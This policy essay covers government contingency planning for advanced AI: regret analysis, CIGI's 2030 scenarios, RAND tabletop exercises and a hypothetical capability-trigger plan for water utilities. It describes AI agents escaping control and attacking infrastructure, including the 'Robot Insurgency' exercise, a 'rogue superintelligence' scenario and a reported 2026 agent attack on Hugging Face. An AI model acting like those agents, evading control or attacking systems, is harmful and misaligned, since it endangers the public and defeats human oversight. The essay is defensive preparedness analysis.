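An example shows what planning for the wrong date can cost. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in either 2028 or 2045. Full defences cost $10 billion and wear out within ten years. If the capability arrives in 2028, a country that has done nothing suffers $40 billion of damage before it can build them. A country that has spent $1 billion on preparation and gets a warning suffers only $5 billion. If the capability arrives in 2045, the danger is obvious years ahead, so either country can build its defences in time and suffers no damage. The table gives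 total costs in billions of dollars. *Regret* is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that happens.

| Plan | Arrives in 2028 | Arrives in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Do nothing for now | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Prepare now, build after a warning | 16 | 11 | 6 |

Preparing now and building later has the smallest regret, but only if the warning comes in time. Without that warning, the plan costs $51 billion in 2028, more than doing nothing would. These figures are invented, but any plan that delays building depends on spotting the danger early.

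A plan can also depend on an unstated forecast. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who want to prioritize frontier research assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy. Those who would rather spread American AI abroad often assume the opposite. If either group is wrong, its strategy could waste money and cause the United States to lose its lead.

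### Planning for the worst plausible case

Leaders rarely choose their crises, and Chorev and Predd (2025) give three American examples in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce the country's commitments abroad, the Arab uprisings drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could see many of the trends behind these events but mostly had no plans for the most difficult forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd think AI could surprise leaders in the same way, so leaders should be ready to change their plans whether they expect fast progress or slow.

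The examples are all crises that happened. A fair test of worst-case planning would also count the times a government prepared for a crisis that never happened.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to have plans. (Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds people in most or all mental abilities.) That is a good reason to have a plan, but it does not help much in choosing one. A measure is worth its cost C if

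p × r × L > C

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, L the harm it would do, and *r* the share of that harm the measure would prevent. If *p* is 5% and L is $1 trillion, a measure that prevents a tenth of the harm is worth up to $5 billion, but one that prevents a thousandth is worth only $50 million. For a threat such as superintelligence, nobody has good evidence about *r*.

Different worst cases can also call for opposite measures. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a choice between controlling AI and distributing it. Planners who fear misuse have reason to restrict access to the best models and limit open-weight ones, while those who fear that a few people will use AI to seize power have reason to spread access widely and make laboratories and governments more open. A government that prepares for only one of these dangers may make the other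 worse.

Planners can make the task more manageable by asking what particular attackers could do. In a discussion published by the Hoover Institution, a researcher distinguishes between checking whether commercial AI products are safe and working out what the worst people in the world could do with frontier AI. Government testers can study what such people could do by giving skilled staff a realistic target and a model without safeguards.

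### Scenarios

A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day scenario workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

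Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios from three uncertainties about AI in 2030. They considered five rates of progress, from a stall to exponential growth. They also considered whether people could reliably control AI, and whether many developers, a few or only one would be at the frontier. This gives

5 × 2 × 3 = 30

combinations, from which they chose five.

| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main tasks for governments |
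|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Little better than in 2026, but easier to control | Encourage adoption, support displaced workers, strengthen cyber and biological defences |
| Precarious precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Limit reliance on AI in critical systems, watch for a sudden jump, be able to pause development |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | Agree on ways to avoid war, make AI companies answer to the public |
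| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Stop any single faction from taking it over, perhaps through international control |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody controls | Prevent it by international agreement; prepare to isolate data centres and shut down much of the internet |

A ministry can test a policy against each row. Rapid adoption of AI, for example, is an obvious aim if progress stalls. In the "precarious precipice", it could leave power grids and banks dependent on agents that sometimes fail, although a country that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind its rivals.

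The choice of scenarios depends on the assumptions of the people who write them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out futures in which AI stays at roughly human level, because they expect companies to reach superintelligence almost immediately by running many fast copies of a human-level system. Many practitioners would disagree, since IST's median dates for human-level AI and superintelligence are six years apart. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030 because Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme cases that governments neglect, so an official who took all five as equally likely would badly misread them.

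None of the five scenarios is mainly about models that are far from superintelligent but hard to control, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In both scenarios without superintelligence, control over AI improves greatly, although the "precarious precipice" includes some risk of accidents and runaway agents. Planners could easily add a scenario about weaker models that are hard to control, since the original grid of 30 has room for one.

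Scenarios also go out of date. In the "precarious precipice" scenario, AI agents in 2030 can complete programming tasks that take an expert several hours or days. By November 2026, press accounts already put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. Other parts of the scenario, such as millions of humanoid robots in factories, are much further off. Planners should check each part against new evidence at least once a year.

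### Exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play the officials who would have to deal with a crisis. RAND has run the largest published series of these exercises on advanced AI. It had held 52 sessions on nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. They first heard that a huge cyberattack had hijacked vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents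 outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The participants' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war that might require moves to protect Taiwan, but they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if a rogue AI agent was responsible. The government could hardly do both, so some participants in every session wanted it to be able to trace AI attacks quickly. The Hugging Face attack a year later showed that tracing was a real problem, since the victim could not tell who was behind it.

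Participants also found that they did not know which machines the government could shut down, or how. They wanted backups for essential services and a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. In the two sessions that discussed public messages, they could not agree on what civilians should do. Some suggested letting civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

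Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those attended the same session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. RAND wanted a range of backgrounds, but the results cannot show how an actual cabinet would behave.

A later series in Europe had more senior participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe ran the project with UK AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for cyberattacks. In the second round, another company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would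 no longer solve the problem.

The European officials had no agreed definition of a national AI crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and they did not know how exposed their countries' critical systems were. They wanted governments to agree in advance on when to escalate.

RAND has also run ten sessions, with 119 participants, on a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

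The main weakness of such exercises is that nobody may act on them. The "Robot Insurgency" report lists seven capabilities and five sets of plans that participants wanted, but it does not say which agency should produce each one or by when. RAND intends to repeat the scenario with some of those capabilities available, which would show whether they help. A government could also put a named official in charge of each missing capability or plan and repeat the exercise six months later.

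Some anecdotal evidence suggests that such preparation is useful. The memo *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy* urges people in AI policy to plan for a sudden crisis, and some people have told its author that planning inspired by it was "very helpful" after the Hugging Face attack.

### A worked trigger plan

In a trigger plan, planners decide in advance which measurement will start which action. Experts in counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness already plan for threats whose form and timing they don't know, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on both fields. The following plan for American water utilities is hypothetical.

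Suppose officials fear a model that could attack a defended utility, a task that would take a skilled person 40 hours. Utilities need nine months to repair their systems, but an open-weight model may match the best closed one after four. If repairs began when a closed model reached 40 hours, they could finish five months too late. At the growth rate that UK AISI estimated in February 2026, cyber capabilities increase about 2.1-fold in five months, so repairs should begin when a closed model reaches 40/2.1 ≈ 19 hours. Because Mythos beat that trend, a cautious planner might choose 15 hours.

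To measure attack capability, CAISI builds a simulated utility network that has active defenders and would take a skilled person 15 hours to attack. It gives every new frontier model and every leading open-weight model ten attempts.

The threshold for a provisional alert is two complete successes. If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 30% will trigger the alert about 85% of the time, while a model with a 5% rate will trigger it about 9% of the time. Testing twenty of these weaker models a year would produce one or two false alarms.

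**Who is told, and the first week.**

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| First four hours | CAISI phones duty officers at CISA, the NSA and the national cyber director's office, and tells the developer |
| Day 1 | CAISI starts 40 more attempts; CISA gets access on terms it has already negotiated; the developer delays any wider release for a week |
| Day 2 | CISA tells utilities what kinds of flaw the model exploited; they close remote connections they don't need and check that staff can run pumps by hand |
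| Days 3–6 | Makers of common utility software use the model to look for similar flaws and start on repairs |
| Day 7 | CAISI reports its results, and the national cyber director confirms or cancels the alert |

A confirmed alert starts the nine-month repair programme. If the model's weights are already public, it is too late to delay the release, so CISA warns the utilities on the first day.

**Reversing a false alarm.** The alert ends on day 7 unless the model succeeds in at least six of the 40 further attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would reach six about 1% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with a true rate of 30%. If the alert ends, CISA sends a correction to everyone it warned, the developer can release the model, and the utilities can reopen their connections. Any official who wants to extend the alert has to give written reasons. The first week's steps are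 all fairly easy to undo, so a mistake should do much less damage than the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June.

This threshold could soon stop being useful, just as UK AISI's simulated attack on a company quickly began to become too easy for Mythos. Once every new model passes the test, a pass gives officials no new information. CAISI would therefore need a harder network ready before models mastered the first. The old test would still be useful for open-weight models, because it would show when anyone could download a model with this ability.

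Thresholds written into law are particularly hard to update. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing AI models, but it set no performance thresholds. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, find this understandable, since such standards can quickly go out of date. But the framework is not due until June 2027, and the Pentagon does not have to assess its major AI systems until January 2028. A law could leave the threshold to a named official and require a review every few months.

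A trigger also cannot work for a model that nobody outside the company tests. The White House's new AI task force plans to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. These warnings could start a response without a test score, but only after something had gone wrong.

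The closest American equivalent is the June 2026 executive order, under which a result on a classified hacking benchmark can lead to a review of up to 30 days. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called the order a blueprint for addressing other AI risks to national security. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that he also wanted the government's voluntary tests to account for AI that can improve itself without human help.

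### Measures that help in every scenario

Some measures are worthwhile however AI develops. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and outside experts to discuss such "no regrets" actions. Participants broadly agreed that serious risks could emerge as AI systems became more capable, even without reaching any single milestone such as AGI.

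Faster software repair is probably the best example. If AI progress stalls, it still protects hospitals and utilities from criminals using existing models. In a race between superpowers, it makes valuable models harder to steal. It would help much less against a rogue superintelligence, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people most likely couldn't stop once it could outthink them. Faster repair might still slow less capable agents that escaped earlier.

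Backup systems and staff who can run equipment by hand are useful in the same way, and they also help after a storm or an ordinary computer failure. RAND (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a regular part of life. In that case, AI's value to a country will depend on how far its benefits exceed the harm from accidents and misuse.

However, calling a measure "no regret" can obscure its drawbacks. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted ways to shut down robots and vehicles, and some suggested building in switches. Others worried about security and civil rights, with good reason, since a hacker who gained control of the switches could stop thousands of vehicles at once. Planners should therefore ask what drawbacks a measure would have if the crisis never came, and whether an attacker could use it.

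### What governments have adopted

The US has created one body to plan for future AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead it, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must prepare a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, study where the technology and America's adversaries are heading, and propose ways to defend against hostile uses of AI.

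The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. By then, work on the fiscal 2028 budget request will normally be finished. The report could shape the fiscal 2029 request, but that money would become available in October 2028 at the earliest, nine months after the committee's mandate ends.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or that the committee had met, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. Banks had asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members may hand the work to subordinates who produce a report without settling the difficult disagreements.

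In November 2025 CNAS proposed a broader plan, in which the National Security Council and the White House science office would lead an interagency working group and report regularly to Congress. The government would prepare contingency plans for particular AI risks, hold regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, and review what went wrong after each incident. These reviews would address the lack of follow-up to both exercises and real attacks.

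President Trump's task force could take on some of this work. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he created it on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. At its first meeting, the group agreed to commission a report on AI's risks and set up a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection. The published account of the meeting does not mention contingency plans, exercises or thresholds for action.
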